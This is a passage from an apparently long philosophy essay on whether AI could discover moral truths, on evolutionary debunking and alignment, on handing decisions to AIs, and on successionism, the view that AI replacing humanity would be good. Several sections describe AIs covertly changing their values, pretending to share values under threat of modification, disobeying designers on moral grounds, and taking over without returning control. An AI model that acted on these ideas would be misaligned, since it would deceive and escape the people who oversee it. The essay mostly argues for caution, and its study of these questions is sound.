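But mathematicians can check these results without trusting the machines that produced them. Lean is a programming language for writing every definition and step of a proof, and its software rejects any step that doesn't follow. OpenAI put its whole Navier-Stokes result into Lean, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in a rival project by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague. Scientific American says that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined Claude's August result, and Claude helped produce a Lean version of it. A checker is also useful in training, since a model can attempt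 thousands of proofs and learn from the ones that pass.

Lean could also check moral arguments. It would confirm that if all pain is bad, then the fawn's pain is bad, and that if only human pain is bad, then the fawn's pain isn't. People who disagree about the fawn mostly disagree about which of these starting points to accept, and Lean can't settle that. Mathematicians choose starting points too, but they can study several kinds of geometry without deciding that only one is true, whereas somebody who has to decide whether to put out the fire can't accept both views about pain.

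### What else could check a moral answer?

A machine might find out what is valuable by looking for moral judgments that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this approach on four language models, which are AI systems that learn by predicting text. An algorithm labeled moral judgments as right or wrong so that the labels fitted together as well as possible, using the model itself to measure the fit and no labels from people. On two of the three sets of test questions, this method did better than ordinary chatbots and every other baseline. Training a model further on these labels worked about as well as training it on labels written by people, or better.

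This result is impressive, but the tests score a model by how closely it matches human judgments. They therefore show that a model can recover much of what people already think, and a machine that had discovered that people were wrong would score poorly. Coherence is also no basis for choosing between two consistent sets of values when only one of them includes concern for deer.

Another candidate is expert opinion. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers are good at spotting bad arguments, but they disagree about so many conclusions that they might not be able to tell whether a machine's surprising conclusion was true or mistaken.

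Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, compares a possible moral AI to AlphaGo, a program that beat top players of the board game Go using moves that professionals then studied and adopted. Lu thinks that if an AI developed its own moral principles and people began to learn from them, we might reasonably say that it had an ethics of its own. But professionals had a good reason to study AlphaGo's moves because it kept winning, and there is no similar test for an AI's unusual moral views.

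People have improved their moral views without a proof checker, for example when they came to reject slavery, and AI might help them do it again. But AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it would succeed in ethics, because much of that success depends on being able to tell when an answer is right.

### Asking the models

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 13 language models and sorted their explanations using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At stage 1 people try to avoid punishment, at stage 4 they uphold law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 they appeal to a social contract or to universal principles. Most people reason at stage 4, but nearly all the models gave explanations that overwhelmingly belonged to stages 5 and 6.

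The models' answers hardly varied with their size, though one would expect larger models to have got further than smaller ones if intelligence were leading them to moral truth. Some models also gave high-minded reasons for choices that belonged to a lower stage. So a model may be able to explain what morality requires and still make choices that don't match its explanation.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares survey answers from models made by most of the major companies with those of a nationally representative sample of people. The survey is based on Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The models differed from the people and from each other, and both differences were larger for more capable models. If the more capable models' answers differed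 from people's because they reflected truths that people had missed, those answers should also have become more alike. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which larger models matched human values more closely.

A model's morals also depend on the language it is using, whereas nobody would expect the truth of a theorem to vary by language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) split models' explanations of their moral choices into sentences and used a dictionary of moral words to score each sentence for different values. The weight of these values shifted from one language to another, though some of the shift may come from the dictionaries, which might not be equally good in every language.

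Even if all the models had agreed, this would not have shown that they were right. They learned from human writing, including much of what philosophers have published about what matters, and companies then trained most of them further to give answers that people like. A model's statement that suffering is bad therefore adds little to the evidence that it is, just as one newspaper doesn't confirm another's story if both copied it from the same agency. *Tracing Moral Foundations* also cites a finding that models change their moral justifications depending on who seems to be asking.

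Language models learned their ethics from people, but so did human philosophers, so this doesn't show that models can't reason about ethics. Lu argues that today's language models can't reason morally, because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next word and can't derive principles for themselves. Sekatskaya thinks this kind of argument confuses what a model learned to do with how it does it. A model might predict text well because it has learned to understand what the text is about. She seems to be right, since Lu's objection would apply equally to mathematical reasoning, and models have proved difficult theorems.

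A better experiment would be to train a model on text with no ethics in it, teach it to reason about science, and then ask it whether anything matters. Such text would be hard to find, because novels, news stories and medical advice contain moral assumptions, and a model trained without them might not understand the question.

### Evolution and the alignment problem

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what arguments like Street's mean for the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values. Philosophers call these evolutionary debunking arguments because, according to them, natural selection gives people beliefs about value whether or not those beliefs are true.

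An engineer who finds such an argument convincing can't just give an AI her own values, since she no longer trusts them. She could tell it to follow whatever moral theory is true, but her belief that this is the right instruction is itself a value judgment, and evolution may have shaped that too. Some philosophers make a narrower argument that tries to debunk only our tendency to favor our own species. If they are right, an AI that faithfully copied human preferences would copy this mistaken tendency as well.

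Even if the engineers settle on good values and train an AI to act on them, it might later come across a debunking argument and change its values, perhaps without telling anyone. Dale and Saad doubt that engineers could prevent this by keeping the AI ignorant of such arguments. The premises are scattered through the text it learns from, and if it noticed that someone had hidden them, it might wonder why. The engineers could instead teach it to accept some debunking arguments and reject others, but it might learn the wrong lesson. For example, an AI that learned to distrust favoritism toward humans because it comes from tribal instincts might conclude that friends and family don't matter.

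An AI could also apply the argument to itself, since people chose its values and people often teach things that aren't true. This is awkward for anyone who expects intelligence to lead to moral knowledge, because a very intelligent machine might conclude that neither evolution nor its training tends to produce true moral beliefs, and give up the ones it had.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little than too much, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good response wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They describe a simple test with three copies of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. The engineers show them made-up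 evidence that evolution, for reasons unconnected with any moral truth, gave people the belief that early death is bad. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly bigger budget, not knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

Three copies of one model might share the same blind spots, though Dale and Saad also suggest using AIs with different designs and training. A parliament that needs wide agreement would tend to block real moral discoveries that only some of its members could appreciate.

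### Handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to be much freer to change its values, and argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about moral questions and change their priorities when they find good arguments. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and don't want to fix their current values forever. The AIs should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says that current models aren't consistent enough.

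The case for handing over to a more intelligent machine depends on how bad the results could be if people got ethics slightly wrong. On one view in population ethics, a population is better the more total welfare it contains, so the best future might hold a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. On another, adding a person makes things better only if that person's welfare is above some critical level, so the same future might be terrible. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a future nobody had tried to optimize would have less than a tenth of that. The first guess depends on the assumption that value can vary enormously between futures that most people would call good.

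The essay also argues that advice from AI wouldn't be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they accept. For instance, people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. If so, those who argue from realism can't assume that finding out what is good would motivate a machine. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't assume this, and wants developers to train AIs to care about doing what is right.

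The main difficulty is knowing whether an AI has found a moral truth or only convinced itself that it has. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking the AI, once we have good evidence that it is skilled at philosophy. But that evidence is hard to get without some way to check the AI's answers, and the essay leaves this problem to a sequel.

Another worry is that people would lose control over their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans could keep the solar system and let the AIs decide what happens elsewhere, and adds that letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. That is true, but the amateur knows it because Carlsen wins. Handing over control would also be hard to reverse. If people keep control now, they can still hand it over later, but AIs that had taken over might not give it back. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for taking back power,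 but it would work only if the AIs respected it.

Whoever built the AIs might also use them to seize power. To prevent this, governments could require AIs from several rival companies to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out. That would make it harder for one company to cheat, but it would be less useful as a test of moral truth, since the companies train their models on much of the same text.

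Sekatskaya, writing in November 2026, draws a different conclusion from moral realism. She says that if an AI became a genuine moral agent and discovered that its designers' values were wrong, it would have a duty to disobey them. She also says that such an AI would depart from our values only where ours were mistaken. This is hard to reconcile with her view that free agents can recognize a duty and still choose to do wrong, since a free AI could then recognize the same duties we do and ignore them.

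In practice, if an AI disobeyed its designers and said it had discovered a moral truth, they would have no easy way to tell whether it had or had simply gone wrong. Sekatskaya thinks that AIs under threat of modification will only pretend to share our values. Her main proposal, which doesn't ultimately rely on realism, is a social contract that gives them rights and makes it in their interest to cooperate.

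### If there is nothing to discover

An anti-realist can't expect AI to discover values that hold whatever anyone thinks, but AI's moral reasoning could still be very useful to her. AI could help scientists settle the factual questions behind some moral disagreements, such as whether fish feel pain. It could also point out conflicts among a person's values. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt animals for fun but spends his weekends catching and releasing fish may never have considered whether the two conflict.

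On a view like Street's, what is valuable for you depends on what you would value in reflective equilibrium, which hardly anyone has time to reach. An AI that knew you well could predict what you would value then, and you could go through the reasoning yourself to see whether you agreed.

People might reach different views, and AI could look for a compromise. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example in which 50 percent of people would, on reflection, want to maximize total welfare, 30 percent would hold some version of the view that what matters is how things go for particular people, and 20 percent would accept a critical level. The AI would then act as if these views held seats in a parliament in the same proportions. The first and last groups, with 70 percent of the seats, would support a proposal to create a new population whose lives were all far above the critical level. Many in the middle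 group would see no moral reason to create extra people, however happy.

AI could also talk people into new values, and an anti-realist has fewer ways to object to that. A realist can say that a machine that persuades everyone to stop caring about deer has misled them, even if they are happy with the change. Most anti-realists would have to object on other grounds, such as whether people would approve of how the machine changed their minds.

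In one respect, though, language models suit anti-realists better than realists. A realist wants to know whether human opinions about value are true, and a model trained on human writing may only repeat them. An anti-realist who thinks that value comes from human attitudes can sensibly look for it in a huge record of what people have cared about and argued over, although animals such as deer have contributed nothing to that record.

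## If value does not depend on humans, should they build AGI to create more of it?

The AIs of the distant future haven't contributed to that record either. Some people think their lives could be so good that humans should build AGI for their sake, even if it ended up replacing us. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. The argument that leads from there to building AGI goes roughly like this:

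1. Value does not depend on humans, so a world without them could still be very good.
2. AI could bring about far more value than humans ever will.
3. People should bring about as much value as possible, whoever has it and wherever it occurs.
4. Building AGI soon is the way to bring about the most value.
5. So people should build AGI soon, even if it takes humanity's place.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 help make premise 4 believable by describing how a future without people could be good.

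### Who would welcome a successor?

The people best known for welcoming AI successors use different parts of this argument, and some hardly use it at all. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who considered future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". This reason for welcoming AI rests on its relationship to us, so someone who thought only humanity mattered could accept it if she counted the machines as family. The philosopher John Danaher similarly argues that creating artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to people now that lives like theirs will continue after they die.

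Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by rewarding them), also compares AIs to children, whom we guide but don't control forever. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the dangers of AI, quotes him asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since humans succeeded earlier species and it is "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last forever. Perhaps it is arrogant, but that doesn't show that whatever came next would be better, since an epidemic that killed everybody would also end our form.

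Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He argues from physics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into more entropy, and he wants to speed this process up. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed it up. A forest fire turns a lot of useful energy into waste heat, and nobody thinks the fire that trapped the fawn was good for that reason.

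Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closer to the argument from value. He thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and compares humanity to a torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

The most careful version of this argument comes from a philosopher. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He rules out forcing anyone, and nobody would have to die early, because people could have artificial children instead of human ones, or have fewer children in each generation. He doesn't say that anyone should hurry, and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, saying only that replacing ourselves is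 the "good and decent thing" to do.

### A symposium in New York

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organized at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The symposium was about how to create a "Worthy Successor", which Faggella defines as an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. The reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers.

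Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and received loud applause. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella told Carson this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

A researcher from a major AI company said over drinks afterward that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. But libraries also preserve human writing, and hardly anyone would find comfort in libraries outlasting us.

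Not everyone there wanted humans to disappear. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve people and perhaps upload their minds to computers. Faggella also chose whom to invite, so the attendees' views are not a reliable guide to how common successionism is among AI researchers.

Some other views are easy to confuse with successionism. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides people who reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. He hesitated for a long time, said yes, and then added that he wanted people to be able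 to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Other people want AI to govern humans, not replace them. Connor Williams calls this "handoverism" in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). Bentham's Bulldog has a similar proposal, which is to let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Williams reports an estimate by Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. But many of these supporters may think a benevolent AI would look after people well. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), an employee of a big AI lab says rule by AI isn't his preferred outcome but is much better than everyone dying.

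It is sometimes hard to tell which view a person holds. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main software. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species, but Musk did not say in the post what would happen to humans.

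### Whose lives count?

Successionists who say that value doesn't depend on humans need only mean that the lives of other beings can be good in themselves. The emotivist O'Neill describes could agree, and could approve now of a future galaxy full of happy machines. So even if Mackie's and Street's arguments against moral realism succeeded, they wouldn't refute successionism.

Vox reporter Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks species have an objective ranking. But a conscious AI would also be someone, and if its life went well, that life would be valuable to it.

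The objection has more force before the AIs exist, because nobody would be worse off if we never created them. Kraut faced the same problem with deer and bare rock. A successionist who rejects goodness simpliciter still has to explain what reason we have to create the AIs.

Shiller tries to give a reason that doesn't depend on any particular theory. Suppose we keep burning coal because it is cheap. Over a century, this affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born into the hotter world than would otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, our choice hasn't made any of them worse off. Most people still think the choice is wrong. Shiller concludes that we have reasons to care how well future beings live, even when our actions determine who they will be. He then argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain to ourselves,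 we should also make it much better when we would sacrifice little. Choosing artificial children over human ones would be one way to do that.

The coal case shows that we can have reasons to improve the future without benefiting any particular person. But a weaker principle can explain it: people shouldn't leave a damaged planet to whoever comes next. That principle doesn't require us to choose the happiest possible successors. Suppose a couple could have a child of their own, who would probably have a good life, or use a donated embryo whose genes would probably lead to a slightly happier one. Few people think the couple ought to choose the donated embryo.

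Shiller anticipates this objection, arguing that there is no clear line between not harming the future and benefiting it, because the future has no fixed course to depart from when everything depends on our choices. He is right that the line is hard to draw, but we can tell a life full of preventable misery from an ordinary human life without saying exactly where the boundary lies.

### Could machines have better lives?

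Natural selection shaped human bodies to survive and reproduce, not to be happy. Shiller points out that we age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Designers could leave all of this out of an artificial creature. It might also need far less land and energy than a human, so the same resources could support many more good lives.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections make life better, because an achievement means more if you might have failed. Shiller agrees, but says that designers could give artificial creatures the obstacles that would do them the most good. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right number of obstacles, and nobody thinks we are lucky to be susceptible to cancer. The second objection is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch than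 to repair bodies that weren't designed to be repaired, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the variety of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be much more varied than people, and that if human variety has some special value, we could keep a few small communities of humans.

Many readers will take the idea of keeping a few humans for variety as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. The argument implies that people are replaceable containers for value, which is how the third ranger sees deer. Shiller accepts the comparison with animals more readily than most successionists do. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources to artificial creatures. That would prevent any more fawns from burning, but only by eliminating fawns altogether.

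All of this assumes that the creatures would be conscious. If they felt nothing, then on Bentham's view or Sapontzis's, nothing could be good for them, and replacing humanity with them would be like replacing it with sophisticated clocks. Shiller assumes that we could make conscious machines, though he sketches an argument for this. The interaction of neurons seems to control everything we do. If artificial parts could do the same work, we could build creatures that behaved as we do for similar reasons, and we would feel considerable pressure to think that they had experiences like ours.

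But feeling pressure to believe something is different from knowing it, and Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious mind. Some sympathizers make their support depend on whether the AI is conscious. For example, the episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

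Doubt about whether AIs would be conscious wouldn't by itself stop someone who maximizes expected value. Suppose AIs would have a million times as much happiness as humans if they were conscious, but there is only a 1 percent chance that they would be. The expected amount of happiness would still be ten thousand times as large. Someone who accepts this reasoning would bet the existence of every conscious being we know of on a 1 percent chance, which most people would take as a reason to distrust the reasoning. Even someone who accepts it should want to find out more before betting.

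The answer also depends on what makes a life valuable. Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* sets out several views on which AIs could matter more than humans. If moral standing depends on pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might matter more than we do. If it depends on the ability to reason, a machine that reasons better might matter more. A brilliant machine that never enjoyed anything would be an excellent successor if reasoning is what counts, but a worthless one if pleasure is. Anyone who wants to build a worthy successor has to choose between such views first, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

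### Boredom and paperclips

Even if AIs could have wonderful lives, the AIs that people actually build might not want such lives to exist. Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile*, argues that any future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come, in detail, from human morality. Value has many ingredients, he thinks, and leaving out just one could ruin everything. He gives three examples of minds that have nearly all of our values:

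- A mind without our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that wanted the feelings we want, but didn't care whether they matched reality, might feel forever that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and never do either.
- A mind that didn't care about experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

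A hedonist should find only the last of these worthless. If pleasure is the only good, a universe that replays its best moment forever is about as good as a universe can be. So how fragile value is depends on what is valuable. But the hedonist still needs an AI whose goal is to create pleasure. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a very intelligent AI could just as easily have a different goal. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

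Yudkowsky thinks beings other than humans can matter. He says he would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. In the terms of the earlier table, his view of what can have value is broad, but he thinks the standards for judging what counts as an improvement exist, as far as we know, only in human brains. If people gave up trying to pass those standards on, the result would probably be dull rather than wonderfully alien.

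Yudkowsky and Soares make the same reply to successionists. They care about minds in general, whether those run on neurons or transistors, and they hope humanity will one day build minds greater than its own. But most possible minds don't share this concern for other minds. An AI that wanted resources for its own purposes could prevent any other civilization, human or not, from arising in its part of the universe. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because people who want a future with many kinds of mind can't give all the power to a mind that wants only one kind of thing.

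Soares illustrates this with a story. An engineer says he isn't worried about AI, because its values will be complicated and he likes complexity. The AI then kills everyone, burns the stars for energy and fills the galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures act out exaggerated versions of whatever the AI picked up in training. The shows are extremely complex, but nobody watches them, because the AI has no feelings and took itself apart long ago.

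Soares's story shows that a complex future could be worthless, but not that this is likely. An AI trained on human writing might pick up some of people's concern for each other. In the story, the AI picks up a distorted version, and it is hard to know how much distortion to expect from a machine that nobody has built yet. Successionists who rely on AI's intelligence alone cannot answer this worry. They need AIs that are conscious or want conscious beings to exist, and whose goals allow those beings to live well.

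### Preferring your own kind

In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Nina Panickssery grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counted only biological humans. But she rejects the premise that people should promote value impartially. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't kill or sterilize them to replace them with smarter, kinder, happier people. She feels the same way about humanity, and thinks most people do.

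She doesn't want humans to stay as they are forever. Apes became human gradually, as each generation gave birth to the next, and she would accept further change of that kind if each generation endorsed it. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet. This might increase total value, but the chimps had no reason to work toward it.

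Panickssery says that her preference is hardwired. One reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to overcome. This is a fair point, since having an urge doesn't justify acting on it. But Panickssery can reflect on her preference and still endorse it, and it isn't a preference for hurting anyone. The same reader's better reply was that we might create beings who inspired more love in us than humans do. Panickssery's kind of argument would then start to favor them.

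Her family example combines replacing people with killing or sterilizing them. Killing or sterilizing people is wrong even if nobody is going to replace them, so our horror at the example may have little to do with replacement. Shiller's proposal involves no force. If your brothers and sisters all freely decided to raise artificial children, and these grew up happy, you might be sad that the family line was ending, but nobody would have wronged you. Shiller also thinks that a right to have children may entitle people to have human ones if they prefer. He and Panickssery disagree mainly about whether people should be a little ashamed of wanting human descendants.

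Someone who declines to create AIs takes nothing from anyone, because AIs that never exist don't miss out. That differs from a father taking another girl's life jacket to save his own daughter, so a preference for human descendants is easier to defend than most kinds of favoritism. It would be much harder to defend switching off existing conscious AIs to free up electricity for humans.

Williams would side with Panickssery, since he thought that "it's a human being" was a good enough reason to help. The successionist can answer that a preference shared by most people is still only a preference. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in arguments about preserving them, to see whether the arguments still sound respectable, and many don't. But a North American who wanted there to be North Americans in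 a thousand years wouldn't be doing anything wrong unless she pursued this at other people's expense.

Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery. This is an objection to anyone who would build a successor without asking, but not to Shiller, who wants people to choose replacement.

### Dying out and having died out

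People can agree about the value of AIs' lives and still disagree about whether it would be bad for AI to replace us. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, traces much of this disagreement to the distinction between going extinct, a process, and being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be bad if it made people suffer or die early. Torres distinguishes three views about whether the condition matters too. Equivalence views hold that only the process matters. Further-loss views hold that the absence of humans would also be bad. Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be an improvement.

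Two scenarios illustrate the difference. In one, a superintelligent AI kills everybody. In the other, it uses good arguments to persuade everybody not to have children, and the last people die of old age. We can assume for now that the AI's own existence has no value.

| | AI kills everybody | AI persuades everybody not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
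| **Further loss** | Very bad, and the loss of the future may be much worse than the deaths | Still very bad |
| **Pro-extinction** | Very bad while it happens, though the result is an improvement | Good |

Now suppose the AIs are conscious and their lives are as valuable as ours. Someone with an equivalence view will still care only about how the humans disappeared. She can accept Shiller's gradual replacement and condemn a massacre, however happy the AIs are afterward. People with further-loss views will disagree with each other. A utilitarian who thinks extinction is bad because it prevents trillions of happy lives will see no loss if the AIs live those lives instead. But Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who mourns the singing, friendships, family celebrations and jokes that would vanish with us. Someone who values these particular things may think losing them is bad even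 if the AIs have their own music. Pro-extinctionists who want humans gone because humans wreck the environment may welcome AIs that don't, while those who think conscious life contains too much suffering to be worth starting will want to know whether AIs suffer.

Torres also shows how definitions can hide these disagreements. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even nonbiological ones. If an AI that met these definitions killed every person on Earth, humanity as they define it wouldn't be extinct. Two people could therefore sign the same statement against human extinction even if one was working to build an AI that the other wanted to prevent.

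Torres mostly holds an equivalence view and doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone. The equivalence view is attractively simple, but it implies that a painless, voluntary end to all conscious life would be no loss. Successionists can't accept that, because if nothing is lost when there are no more good lives, it is hard to see what would be gained by creating AIs to live them.

### What a second's delay might cost

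The premise that we should build AGI soon can seem to follow from the size of the universe. Bostrom calculated in 2003 how many lives are lost for every moment that we delay settling it. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. He estimated that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. So the supercluster could support

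10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

simulated human minds at once. If each lived for about a century, every century of delay would cost 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 every second. Even if only biological humans counted, and each star supported ten billion of them, a second's delay would cost more than ten trillion lives.

If these lives would be good and the aim is to maximize total welfare, then speeding up technology by even one second seems to do more good than any ordinary charity could. On this argument alone, a successionist might want to build AGI as soon as possible.

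Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay uses up some of the future, but a catastrophe could destroy all of it, and the future could be very long. Suppose it would last a billion years, with the same amount of value in each. If we build AGI now, we have an 80 percent chance of this future and a 20 percent chance of nothing, so we can expect 800 million good years. If we wait until the chance of success is 81 percent, we can expect 81 percent of whatever is left of the billion years, which is still more than 800 million unless we wait for over 12 million years. Bostrom's rougher estimate was that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in a hundred million.

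So the enormous numbers are a reason to put safety ahead of speed. That doesn't always mean delay, because waiting has risks too. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war or an epidemic that ends civilization for good, and that AGI would prevent it. Then waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, and is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AGI by more than that. The choice depends on which course is safer, and the ten years' worth of lost lives hardly affects it.

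### If AI took over, would the future be lost?

Barnett objects that this reasoning applies to asteroids but not to AI. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, nothing would come afterward. If AIs took over, civilization would continue under their control, and they might spread through the galaxies and create as much value as humans would have. An impartial utilitarian shouldn't care whether humans or AIs create it. Barnett thinks that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future are really relying on a preference for the human species. He agrees that being killed by AI would be terrible for the people alive then, but says this leads to a different argument, about the harms and benefits of AGI to people now living.

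He is right that the two catastrophes differ. How much this matters depends on how good the AIs' future would be. Let *f* be its value as a fraction of the value of a future that humans control. Bostrom's argument in effect assumes that *f* is zero. With a billion-year future, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least

10 million × (1 − *f*) years.

The delay is a million years if the AIs' future would be 90 percent as good as ours, and still 100,000 years if it would be 99 percent as good. Barnett's objection removes the case for caution only if *f* is extremely close to 1 or greater than 1.

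Barnett doesn't claim to know that an AI civilization would be as valuable as ours. When a reader called equal value a very strong claim to make without evidence, Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical. He said the AIs' future could be much better or much worse than ours, and we should suspend judgment until we know more.

Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it is symmetrical, since they think most of the goals an AI might have lead to empty galaxies. But suppose Barnett is right, and there is an even chance that the AIs' future would be worth nothing and an even chance that it would be worth twice as much as ours. If we count the value of our future as 1, the expected value of letting AIs take over before anyone knows which is also 1. If we find out first, we can let them take over only if their future would be worth 2, and keep control otherwise. The expected value is then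 1.5. On Bostrom's figures, it would be worth waiting millions of years for an improvement like that, provided that humans survived the wait and had some way of finding out.

A successionist who is unsure whether AIs would be conscious, or what they would want, has a strong reason to be patient. She might want a great deal of research into consciousness and how AIs acquire their goals, with humans remaining in charge until that research succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as far from successionism as anyone in the debate, recommend something similar. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday but back off for now, because nobody yet knows how to make the result good.

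Successionists who want to hurry sometimes say that AI is coming anyway. Barnett and his co-authors write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to begin it. If that is true, hurrying brings the AIs' future forward by a few years out of perhaps a billion, which is worth almost nothing on impartial grounds. Hurrying would matter more if it changed what kind of AI took over. Kulveit observes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, when they need to defend the kind that is likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

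### Why people believe it

Kulveit thinks that successionism is false and dangerous, but most of the essay explains why it might spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI have heard that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine machines surpassing everything we are proud of, and dreadful to imagine everyone dying. People also like to be on the winning side, and are used to thinking of new technology as progress. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of these tensions, because in it the builders are heroes and the future is good. Kulveit expects this story to appeal most to those who work closest to AGI.

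This sounds plausible, and it fits some of what people said at Faggella's symposium. But Kulveit supports it with quotations from successionists, which show what they believe but not why they came to believe it. One reader objected that somebody could write nearly the same essay about AI safety, because people who believe they are saving the world from AI can also see themselves as heroes.

A correct explanation of why people hold a belief needn't show that the belief is false. A man might believe that smoking causes cancer only because his mother hated the smell of cigarettes and told him it did when he was four. He would still be right, but his belief would be poor evidence that smoking causes cancer. Likewise, if AI researchers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that many clever ones accept it is poor evidence for it. This doesn't affect their arguments,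 whose premises still need to be checked.

Successionists can offer their own explanations of why people disagree with them. Shiller finds it understandable that creatures attached to their own existence resist his conclusion, and he compares this attachment to biases in favor of one's own sex or race. Panickssery herself says that biology gave her the preference for her own kind. Anyone who dismisses successionism because it comforts the people who build AI must also let successionists dismiss her preference because natural selection produced it.

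## If value does depend on humans, is there still a case for making AGI a priority?

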